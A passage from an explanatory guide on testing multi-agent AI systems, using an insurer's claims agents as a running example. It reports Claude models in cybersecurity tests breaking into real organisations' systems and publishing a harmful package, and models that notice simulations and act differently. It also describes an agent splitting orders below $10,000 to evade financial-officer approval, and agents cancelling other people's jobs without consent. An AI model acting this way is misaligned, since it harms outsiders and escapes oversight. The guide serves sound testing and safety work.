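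In a much simpler version, a failure rate of 1% is still possible after 300 pilot claims without a failure, so the next 300 might contain about three failures. If the insurer can tolerate that, it processes them. If none of them fail either, the highest plausible failure rate halves to 0.5%, and the next step can be 600 claims, again with about three possible failures. After five steps without a failure, the pilot would have covered 9,600 claims.

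This works only if the insurer discovers failures before the next step begins. A payment to the wrong account may prompt a complaint within days, but a forged invoice that every agent accepted could go unnoticed for months. The insurer would then count failures as clean runs and expand because of them.

### From a simulated failure rate to a real one

Agents will often do worse on real claims than on simulated ones. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety factor:

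estimated live failure rate = *p* × *n*

Here *p* is the failure rate in simulation and *n* is the safety factor. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex environment. With 2 failures in 400 simulated claims, *p* is 0.5%. A factor of 3 would give a live rate of 1.5%, so the insurer should plan for about 6 failures in the next 400 claims.

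That is better than assuming the simulated rate will carry over unchanged. But if the simulation produced no failures, the formula gives zero for any factor. The insurer can multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After 300 clean runs, that bound is about 1%, so a factor of 3 would give a cautious estimate of 3%.

A harder problem is that *n* is a judgement. One analyst might choose 2 and another 10, and the simulation provides no way to tell who is right. Using a single factor also assumes that the simulation understates every failure equally. Agents may misread invoices about as often in a sandbox as in live use, but they can't misunderstand a claims adjuster in a sandbox that has no adjusters, and no factor will reveal a failure that the simulation leaves out.

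The pilot gives the insurer a chance to check its factor. With 12 failures in 400 pilot claims and 2 in 400 simulated ones, the observed ratio is 6. To find a 95% interval, take the logarithm of the ratio and allow for chance in both counts:

ln 6 ± 1.96 × √(1/2 − 1/400 + 1/12 − 1/400) ≈ 1.79 ± 1.49

Converting back from logarithms gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 27. So the pilot failure rate is probably higher than the simulated one, but the data are consistent with a factor of 2 or 20, and the original guess of 3 is still plausible. Most of the uncertainty comes from having seen only two simulated failures. If the insurer ran 4,000 simulated claims and saw 20 failures, the range would shrink to about 3 to 12.

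The pilot measured the rate directly at 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 5%, so the insurer no longer needs the factor to predict how the same system will perform on similar claims. The factor is more useful later, when the insurer has simulated a new version and wants a rough estimate of its performance on real claims.

### Severity sets the amount of evidence

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable if the failure is sending a letter twice, but not if it is paying a stranger. Reid and colleagues likewise say in their 2026 report that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor.

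The 2025 report's questions about consequences also help to plan the tests.

| Question | Milder case | More serious case | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far can the harm spread? | One claimant gets the same letter twice | Every home claim goes through with the wrong deductible | Cap the number of claims in each step of the pilot |
| How fast does it develop? | Errors build up over several weeks | Hundreds of payments leave within an hour | Install an automatic stop, because a weekly review is too slow |
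| Can anyone reverse it? | Staff correct the claim file | A family without emergency housing money sleeps in its car | Require much more evidence, or keep a person in charge of the decision |
| Does it cause further failures? | The error ends with the claim | A false fraud flag makes the customer's next claim look suspicious | Test a series of linked claims as well as single ones |

When the harm is mostly financial, the insurer can use its severity to calculate how many test runs it needs. Suppose the insurer will accept an expected loss of $2,000 per thousand claims from any one failure mode. A duplicate letter that costs $20 would then be acceptable in 10% of claims, and about 30 clean runs would be enough to support that rate. A duplicate payment of $4,000, which is below the limit for human approval, would be acceptable in only 0.05% of claims, and supporting that rate would take about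 6,000 clean runs.

Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the worst failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause a death only about once in 100 million miles, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that would take 12.5 years of driving day and night. An insurer facing a similarly rare and serious failure should limit what its AI agents can do, for instance by delaying payments so that staff can cancel them, and then test the delay.

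Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in one score. GovTech multiplies an impact score by a likelihood score, and in its fact-checking example keeps only the risks that score more than 9. This is quick, but it excludes a failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, however severe that failure would be. The scores also depend heavily on judgement. In the same example, errors passing unchecked down a chain of agents scored only 6, yet the team later named false information spreading through several checking steps as one of the three main risks remaining after its safeguards.

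### When close supervision hides failures

Pilots often involve more human supervision than the organisation plans for full use. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervision can hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less.

Suppose the agents get 40 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the claims they check. If people review every pilot claim, only 4 wrong claims get through. If the insurer later reviews a random tenth of the claims, about 36 get through, nine times as many, even though the agents' error rate hasn't changed.

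The insurer can avoid this surprise by recording the agents' decisions before anyone corrects them, but in a multi-agent system that may not be enough. If a supervisor fixes a misread invoice as soon as the intake agent enters it, the assessment and fraud agents never receive the error, so the pilot can't show whether they would have caught it. To find out, the insurer can replay the claims that supervisors corrected in the sandbox, this time without the corrections.

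The insurer can also relax supervision in steps, from every claim to half and then a tenth, while a separate team examines a random sample of the rest. Each step is a small pilot. If the rate of uncorrected errors rises by more than the reduced checking explains, the insurer should restore the supervision and find out why.

The supervisors need testing as well. After the system has handled hundreds of claims correctly, people tend to trust it and check less carefully. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend putting known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. A reviewer who caught nine errors in ten during a quiet pilot may catch far fewer with 300 claims waiting. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking queue length, the time reviewers spend on each decision and how often they overrule the agents. The insurer should also reserve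 some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills to notice mistakes.

### When the sandbox is not sealed

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which an assumption of staged testing was false: that a failure in the sandbox can't hurt anyone outside it.

All four happened during tests of how well Anthropic's Claude models could attack computer systems. The models had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model reached a database containing several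 hundred rows of that company's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It had changed its mind by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had rerun parts of one incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and would risk harm to complete a narrow task. Each incident involved a single agent, unlike OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But a group of agents depends on the sandbox in the same way.

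The failures were also easy to miss. Anthropic found the first three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs. Before then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had run. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of those six. Even the larger search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

Anthropic had not expected behaviour this severe from its earlier testing, so its researchers built simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for the real world. The insurer would face the same problem if it went back to an earlier stage after an incident, because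 its agents might recognise the simulation and act differently than they would in real use.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for a way around it. A monitor should be able to end a run that exceeds its limits. Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

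Most of this applies to the insurer. Its most likely mistake is to leave the payment agent with working bank credentials in the sandbox. The sandbox should not contain the real credentials, and before each round of tests somebody should try to send one cent from it to an account the insurer owns and check that the money does not arrive. The insurer should also not rely on telling the agents that the payments are pretend, because the payments will be real if the isolation fails.

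### Monitoring after release

Once the system is in full use, the insurer needs to notice when its performance gets worse. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing its performance with the figures from its initial deployment. Checking 100 randomly chosen claims each week can be a slow way to detect a decline.

If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the insurer would expect about 20 failures in its sample over ten weeks instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would catch the doubling about 84% of the time, and would sound about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. Over those ten weeks, an insurer with 2,000 claims a week would get about 200 more claims wrong than it expected.

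The insurer still needs a random sample because it can reveal failures that nobody reports. But the insurer should add faster signals for the failures that matter most, such as the total paid per hour, the number of payments per claim and complaints about missing money. A sudden change in one of these should pause the payment agent while someone investigates. If a failure is severe enough, one confirmed case should return the system to the sandbox.

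The monitoring itself can break, and a system with a broken alarm looks just like one without failures. About once a month, the insurer could feed a harmless test case into each alarm to check that it still alerts a person.

### Changes that require a new test

Reid and colleagues say that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent for testing purposes. They suggest trying several wordings with the same meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If it changes a lot, even a small prompt edit warrants a proper retest.

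| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent may fail on different claims even if its average improves | Every stage, starting with simulation |
| Prompt | New wording can change what the agent does and what it tells the others | Simulation and sandbox, with the old and new prompts on the same claims |
| Tool | It may return data in a new form or allow a new action | Sandbox tests of the agents that use the tool and those that receive its results |
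| Link | Errors and private information can take a new route | The map of the system, then sandbox tests of all the agents together |

A short pilot is also sensible after any change to a prompt, tool or link that could affect payments. A supplier may sometimes update a model or tool without telling the insurer. Running the same few dozen claims every morning would reveal a large change quickly, though it would miss a subtle one.

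Discarding all earlier evidence after every change would be wasteful, but counting it in full would be risky. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence could carry over when a self-driving car goes from winter to summer in the same city. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In its example, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. Under these assumptions, extra winter data eventually added almost nothing.

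The car itself stayed the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The insurer therefore cannot use the same ratio to decide how much earlier evidence counts for a new language model. But the example shows how much less earlier evidence can count after a change, even when there are good reasons to think the change is harmless.

After any change, the insurer should compare individual claims as well as failure rates. Suppose the insurer tests the old and new models on the same 400 claims, and each fails on 12. The failure rate is unchanged, but if only four of those claims are the same, the new model has failed on eight that the old one handled correctly. Somebody should read those eight before the new model influences a real payment.

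## Simulations and stress tests

Much of the evidence from the early stages comes from simulation, in which real agents work in an artificial environment. Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of pre-deployment testing because it runs long enough for the agents' shared history to affect their behavior.

### Building a simulation

A simulation needs an environment, the agents, the channels between them and the safeguards around them.

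The environment is everything the agents can observe or change, and it has to respond to what they do. If the payment agent pays for a dented bumper, the account balance should fall, and the records should show the first claim if someone files a second one for the same bumper. Developers can write fixed rules for this, fit a model to past data, or have a language model describe what happens next. A language model can answer a question that nobody foresaw, such as whether the claimant still has the damaged part, but it may also generate a reply that treats a paid claim as unpaid, so fixed rules are safer for money and records.

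The agents should be the ones the insurer will deploy, with the same model, prompts, tools and memory. If the insurer substitutes a cheaper model, it will be studying a different system from the one it intends to use.

Small details of how agents communicate, such as message delays, can decide a simulation's result. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated personal assistants that place a shared food order or book a trip for a group. In each group, one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Messages between assistants could arrive late, after the order had been placed. In 94–99% of the runs in which a team placed an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the assistant that placed it. The request was in that assistant's context in time in only 47–67% of those runs, a failure that a simulation with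 instant messages would have missed.

The safeguards in the simulation need realistic weaknesses too. If a simulated reviewer approves every large payment within a second and never makes a mistake, the insurer will not learn what the agents do while 300 payments wait for approval.

### Experiments to run

Once the simulation works, the insurer can change one thing at a time.

A long run might put 2,000 claims through the agents without clearing their memories. If the error rate climbs from 2% in the first 500 claims to 5% in the last 500, a problem may be building up over the run. Clearing the memories halfway through a second run would show whether the memories are the cause.

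When the insurer tests equivalent wordings of the fraud agent's instructions, it should also run the original wording several times, because results vary even when nothing changes. If the agent holds 4–5% of claims each time with the original wording but anywhere from 3% to 9% with the rewrites, the wording affects how many claims it holds.

Adding agents can reveal a size at which the system stops working. Paliskara and colleagues built another environment in which each agent ran jobs for one researcher and all the agents shared one budget. The share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

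The insurer can also switch off the document reader for an hour, or replace the intake agent with a version that misreads one amount in ten. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, which made them more robust to adversarial agents but worse at using what their best member knew. A team that copes well with a faulty agent may be doing the same, so it is worth also testing it with one agent that has better information than the rest.

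One particularly informative design stops the system partway and continues from the same point under two conditions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) did this with agents that each had to send a job to resource A or resource B. For two rounds every agent had chosen B. The researchers then made one agent try A, where its job succeeded. In one version they told the other nine agents about the success, and in the other they did not. When told, agents running on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, went from never choosing A to always choosing it. The agents' private histories were identical in both versions, so the news of the success explains the change.

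### Baselines

All nine agents in that experiment chose A, as the evidence suggested, but A could complete only six jobs and B stood idle. With a coordinated split, they would have completed eight. That standard may be unfair, because the agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. If each had independently chosen A about three times in four, they would still have completed 7.4 jobs on average. The lack of coordination therefore accounts for only 0.6 of the two lost jobs, and the other 1.4 were lost because every agent made the same choice.

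A known optimum like this is usually available only in a simulation. It is easy to obtain for the claims system because whoever writes the test claims also decides the correct payments. Reid and colleagues recommend three other comparisons.

One useful comparison is with a single agent that does the whole job. If the multi-agent claims system gets 92% of simulated claims right and one agent with the same tools gets 94%, dividing the work is making the results worse. The insurer can also compare the agents with its own claims staff, provided both get the same information. Staff who can phone the repair shop, for example, have an advantage unrelated to judgement. Comparing the system with its own earlier results shows whether it is getting worse.

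Tests of a fix also need a baseline. Paliskara and colleagues took group orders and bookings that had failed and ran them again with various fixes. For teams running on Claude Opus 5, rerunning the failed cases with no fix succeeded 46% of the time, and letting only a designated lead assistant check out succeeded 47% of the time. Without the plain rerun, the designated lead could have been mistaken for a useful fix. Blocking the checkout until the assistant had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

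### Breaking the system on purpose

Red teaming means deliberately disturbing or attacking a system to see how it fails. The attacker may be a person who writes misleading claims, but a program that corrupts a file is often enough. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend inserting faults wherever information passes from one part of the system to another, and recording whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

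| Place | Fault to insert | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Remove the policy number from the intake agent's form | The assessment agent should ask for the number and not invent one |
| Memory | Add a false note that a certain repair shop charges $400 an hour | How many later claims the note affects |
| Tool | Make the document reader return an empty page | The intake agent should try again or stop, and not guess the amount |
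| Other agents | Replace the assessment agent with one that approves everything | The fraud agent should still hold forged invoices |

The damage can differ greatly between these places. A wrong hourly rate in one handoff might cause a $200 overpayment and no further loss. If the same rate sits in a shared memory and affects 30 claims, the insurer loses $6,000. The 2025 report suggests measuring this amplification in money. It also suggests giving a human manager the final result and timing how long the manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

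The people who run these tests should not be under pressure to finish the project. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to make the red team independent of the developers, or to reward it for finding real problems.

Stress tests suit rare failures because testers can create the conditions that trigger them instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose the document reader returns an empty page for one claim in a thousand, and the agents then invent an amount 40% of the time. This would affect 4 claims in 10,000, so the insurer would need about 7,500 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the insurer makes the reader return an empty page every time, six runs are enough, since the chance that the agents invent no amount in any of them is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

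The price of this efficiency is that the failure rate in the stress test is not the failure rate in use. The two are related as follows:

failure rate in use = how often the condition occurs × how often the system fails when it does

The stress test estimates only the last term. For an empty page, the insurer can get the other term from the document reader's logs and multiply the two, which gives 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.04%. This result assumes that the artificial fault resembles the natural one. The calculation is much harder for deliberate fraud, because nobody knows how many claimants will try a particular trick, and more of them will try it once it works.

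*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that an attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose, the conditions they worked under, and how they judged success. The number of attempts matters too. A trick that works 10% of the time will work at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so two teams could report 10% and 65% for the same weakness. The paper is about comparing one system or attack with another, but the effect of testers' choices is also a good reason not to read a success rate as a forecast. A single success is still worth acting on if the failure would be serious, because it proves that the failure is possible.

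### When the agents' goals conflict

Some failures can occur without a fault or an attacker. This can happen when agents have mixed motives, meaning their goals partly overlap and partly conflict. Simulation is especially useful for studying these failures because they develop over many rounds.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer. Its inventory agent's goal is to keep products in stock, and its cash-flow agent's goal is to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. When a product occasionally sells out, the inventory agent raises its orders to keep a three-month buffer. The cash-flow agent responds to the extra spending by delaying orders, and the inventory agent then marks every order "critical" to get it processed at once. The cash-flow agent starts requiring the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent starts splitting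 large orders into orders of $9,999.

Suppose the retailer needs $45,000 of stock and the supplier gives 6% off any order above $40,000. A single order would save $2,700 but need approval. The inventory agent can instead place four orders of $9,999 and one of $5,004, none of which needs approval. The retailer then loses both the discount and a safeguard, because the financial officer no longer sees large purchases.

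None of this would show up in the agents' own targets. The share of products in stock and the cash conversion cycle (the time between paying a supplier and receiving money from customers) may both look good. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest simulating several months of purchases and recording the retailer's profit alongside both targets. They would also measure how quickly ordering returns to normal after a supply disruption. The order log should show whether split orders and "critical" labels become more common, and an AI judge could classify each change to an order as cooperative, hostile or an attempt to get around a rule.

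Another measure compares the agents' results with the best available compromises between two goals. A compromise is Pareto efficient if neither goal can be improved without making the other worse. Suppose the agents keep 94% of products in stock with $800,000 tied up in goods. If a simple fixed ordering rule achieves the same 94% in the same simulation with $650,000, the agents are tying up at least $150,000 more than they need to. Outside a simulation, the retailer would rarely know what the best compromise was.

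A large number of $9,999 orders is suspicious, but some products may cost that much. To check, testers can lower the simulation's approval limit to $5,000 and run the same months again. If the orders now cluster just below $5,000, the agent is responding to the limit and not to the price of the goods.

The claims system could develop the same problem. If the insurer instructs the assessment agent to settle claims quickly, and payments above $5,000 wait two days for human review, the agent has a reason to approve a $9,000 repair as two payments of $4,500. The insurer could prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid on a claim. It could then test the new rule in a simulation to see whether the agent starts splitting one claim into several.

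### Fishing and bargaining

GovSim, from Piatti and colleagues in 2024, is an earlier simulation of such conflicts. Five agents share a renewable resource that can run out, and they discuss their plans every month. The scenarios involve a fishery, a pasture and pollution.

A simplified fishing example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain, which grow back to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. Each has then caught 25 tons in total, whereas if each had taken 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons in a year. But an agent that takes 10 tons while the others take 15 ends up with less than they do.

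Reid and colleagues report that with neutral instructions, the language models in GovSim usually exhausted the shared resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. They conclude that the people running a shared resource should enforce limits, because agents that voluntarily hold back lose out to those that don't.

LLM-Deliberation, another of these older simulations, has six agents negotiate over five issues. Each agent has private preferences and a minimum deal it can accept. Researchers can make agents cooperative or greedy, or instruct one to sabotage the talks. The simulation shows whether the agents reach a deal, and whether a different deal would have left some of them better off without leaving any worse off.

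Both are research tools, not tests of any company's system. An insurer could use a similar game as a cheap first test, ideally replacing the fish with a scarce resource of its own. For example, several copies of the intake agent might share a daily allowance of pages for the document reader. If they used it up by noon on trivial claims, that behaviour would be worth investigating in the sandbox.

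### Separate agents for separate people

Paliskara and colleagues came closer to ordinary work with 77 scenarios in four environments, where each agent served a different person and everyone depended on one shared resource. The environments covered group orders and bookings, a research budget, a queue of software changes awaiting release, and a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients. A single agent could handle any individual request, so poor results would mostly reflect a failure to coordinate.

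The researchers ran each scenario in several arrangements, usually 20 times each. In one, a single coordinator served everybody. In another, each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. A third gave each person an agent but no direct way to send messages. The study covered up to five models, depending on the environment, including these two from Anthropic:

| Environment and score | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
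|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue: value of released changes, as a share of the optimum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For the group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as the teams with messages.

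In one research-budget scenario, four people had jobs that together needed 288 million tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. The agents had to decide which jobs to drop. For some jobs, the first three of ten parts earned 63% of the value, so an agent could compromise by giving up the other seven and still keep most of the value for its user. The researchers calculated the optimum by checking every combination of jobs that fitted the budget. The agents never received the numerical values, but their users' messages described deadlines and consequences.

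The budget teams did badly partly because many agents did nothing and others used tokens on jobs they never finished. Adding a lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise total value improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Appointing a safety lead had a similar effect in the sepsis experiment, although here the lead oversaw a budget.

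Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had a higher group score than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the interference was good, even though a researcher could lose an overnight job. A simulation of mixed motives should therefore also record the result for each person. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that agents can achieve high success rates by exploiting one another.

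In the clinic, more communication did not reliably help. Opus 5 agents without direct messages, which could still coordinate through shared patient notes, succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for agents with messages in the same set of runs. In 80% of the cases where messaging teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run, so missing information was often not the problem. Success rose from 71% to 95% when every agent was told not to offer an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The coordinator had a lower success rate, 84%, but had not received these instructions.

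The comparison with a coordinator also mixes two differences, because a coordinator does not have to negotiate and starts with everybody's information. In the clinic, much of the gap for three of the five models disappeared when each patient gave all the details in one call, which suggests that scattered information was a large part of their difficulty. A single coordinator is not always an option, since two people in a dispute may not want to share an agent.

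The requests in these environments conflicted only mildly. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes a harsher experiment by Anthropic, in which three copies of Claude had contradictory tasks on a shared server. Paliskara and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into a "turf war".

### What a simulation leaves out

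The percentages in the table probably do not apply to any real clinic. Language models helped write all the scenarios, and the researchers chose constraints that would force the agents to compromise. The simulated clinic's software also affected the results by retiring any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in nearly all the runs of one model's teams without messages, and some patients' calls then went unanswered. A clinic with different software might never have this problem. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over than the percentages. For example, any agent that can act before reading its messages may ignore a request sent in time.

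Reid and colleagues list several simplifications that make a simulation practical but can hide failures.

| Simplification | What the insurer could miss |
|---|---|
| Testing one agent alone | Two agents on the same model accept the same forged invoice |
| Offering fewer tools | The payment agent chooses the wrong one of twelve tools, though it never erred with three |
| Using a game in place of the real task | An agent that shares fish fairly still splits payments to avoid a delay |
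| Stopping after a short time | The inventory agent has not yet discovered that it can split orders |
| Supplying tidy data | The intake agent cannot read a handwritten invoice |

Removing all these simplifications would take a lot of compute. A single run of all 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish, with a messaging team on Opus 5, takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 46 million per scenario. The insurer could run most of its experiments on a simple version and repeat only the most important ones without the simplifications. If the results differ, it can restore one simplification at a time to find which one caused the difference.

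### Simulated people

The claims system also needs claimants who answer questions, and the cheapest way to get them is to have a language model play the part. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this practice on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. They kept the service agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and on 75.9% when it was Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, so chance may explain some of this difference of almost 9 percentage points, but probably not most of it.

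That 9-point difference is between one simulated customer and another. To compare simulated customers with real people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Each level was the number of times the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants from the United States, the rate was 45.2%.

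The averages are close, but they conceal large errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with real people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. The researchers summarised these differences as a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with humans at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts at that level. The formula uses the absolute value of each difference, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The result was 15.1 percentage points.

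Part of this error may come from the way the levels were set. A task on which the agent normally succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), and would then count as impossible. Real customers would seem to do better on it even if the simulation were perfect. The way the levels were set cannot easily explain why the calibration error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% against 50.6%).

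*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake where a person would have objected. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so the insurer should not assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

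The insurer can calibrate its simulated claimants with a small study. It could take 60 past claims in which the intake agent needed more information, and have both people and language models play the claimants. It should calculate the calibration error separately for different groups of people, and use separate runs to decide which claims are difficult. If the simulated claimants are too helpful, the insurer can instruct them to withhold a date until the agent asks for it, send the wrong photograph first, or complain about a repeated question. It should then check the revised claimants on new claims, because it may have tuned them to the original 60.

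## Reading agent logs with human and AI judges

A simulation of 2,000 claims produces a lot of text, and a human or AI judge has to work out from it whether, how and where the agents failed. The findings depend on what the system recorded and on which judge reads it.

### What a system can record

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list several kinds of data that an organisation can collect from its agents. Each leaves something out.

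| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| State of the environment, such as the claim file and the account balance | Whether the right person received the right amount | Which agent caused a wrong amount |
| Actions | What each agent did, and when | What information the agent had at the time |
| Messages | Whether the policy number reached the assessment agent | Whether the assessment agent used it |
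| Memory and plans | Whether a false note is available to later claims | Whether the note changed a decision |
| Stated reasoning | What the agent wrote before it acted | Whether that text determined the action |
| Task progress | Which stages the claim has passed | Whether the agents did those stages correctly |
| Operating figures, such as response times and the number of tool calls | Slow tools and agents stuck in a loop | Errors in a claim that ran smoothly |

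The insurer can also pause an agent and ask it what it knows about the claim, though the answer has the same weakness as its stated reasoning.

The hardest failures to find are those that don't show up in the operating figures. For example, an agent might stop before the task is done and write a polite closing message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such failures in 660 customer service runs. They measured how far the numbers inside the model were from their usual values in successful runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, this measure ranked the failed run as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar measure based on the text. The internal measure's score fell to 62% when they kept only failures without any tool error and added runs from an earlier set. An insurer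 that rents its model from a supplier usually has no access to these internal numbers.

### Why stated reasoning may not explain an action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and it does not necessarily describe the process that produced the action. It is the most tempting part of a log to trust because it reads like an explanation.

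Sometimes an agent's stated plan visibly contradicts its action. The payment agent might write that it will wait for the fraud check, then send the money without waiting. Cemri and colleagues' 2025 list of failures includes this kind of mismatch. A plausible explanation that fits the action but had little influence on it is harder to notice. Reid and colleagues point out that an analyst who wants to measure how the agent decides may only be measuring how well it generates explanations.

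A 2026 check by Caban suggests how often this could happen. Three language models answered questions about research papers and had to quote the sentence that supported each answer. A program then searched the papers for the quotations, and 8–10% of them did not appear there. Some of those answers may still have been correct, but the missing quotations cannot have been the evidence for them.

The insurer can test an agent's stated reason by changing the detail it refers to. If the fraud agent writes that it held a claim because the invoice had no date, the insurer can add a date and run the claim again several times. If the agent holds the claim just as often, the missing date probably wasn't the reason.

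Stated reasoning is still worth recording because it can help a reader find an error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three AI judges to find the faulty step in 311 failed runs of an agent that plays a text game. The judges were right 56–59% of the time when they could see the agent's reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points without it. The benefit may be smaller for ordinary failures, because each error in these runs came from an instruction deliberately added to the agent's prompt, which could have left unusually clear signs in the reasoning. An insurer can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then check the claim file and the action log to see what happened.

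### People, AI judges and fixed rules

A person, an AI judge or a fixed rule can read the logs.

| Reader | Cost and scale | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Minutes to hours per log, so usually a sample | They get tired, and experts disagree about unclear cases |
| AI judge | Cheap enough for thousands of logs | It invents evidence, gives nearly every log the same label, or makes the same errors as the agents |
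| Fixed rule | Almost free, so every log | It applies the wrong test perfectly consistently |

People are usually the best standard available, but they are slow. Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experts to read 289 logs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The experts needed about 14 minutes for a log with 8 steps and 31 minutes for one with 33 steps. At 14 minutes each, reading all of an insurer's 2,000 weekly claims would take 467 hours each week, or about 12 full-time staff.

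A rule works well when the answer is in a field, for example whether the payment equals the approved amount, but it works badly on prose. Caban cites a study by Gurram that measured how well several methods agreed with two human annotators, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). A rule that searched for matching text scored 0.05. One small AI judge scored 0.57 and a panel of three scored 0.43, so adding judges does not always help. The two annotators scored 0.84 with each other.

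The insurer can combine these methods. Rules can check every payment, an AI judge can read the messages, and people can read the logs the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

### How to calibrate an AI judge

Reid and colleagues advise checking an AI judge against human readers on the particular system it will judge. The insurer could do this as follows:

1. Define the category narrowly. "The assessment agent used an amount that differs from the invoice" is better than "the agents communicated badly", because the evidence for it is in the log.
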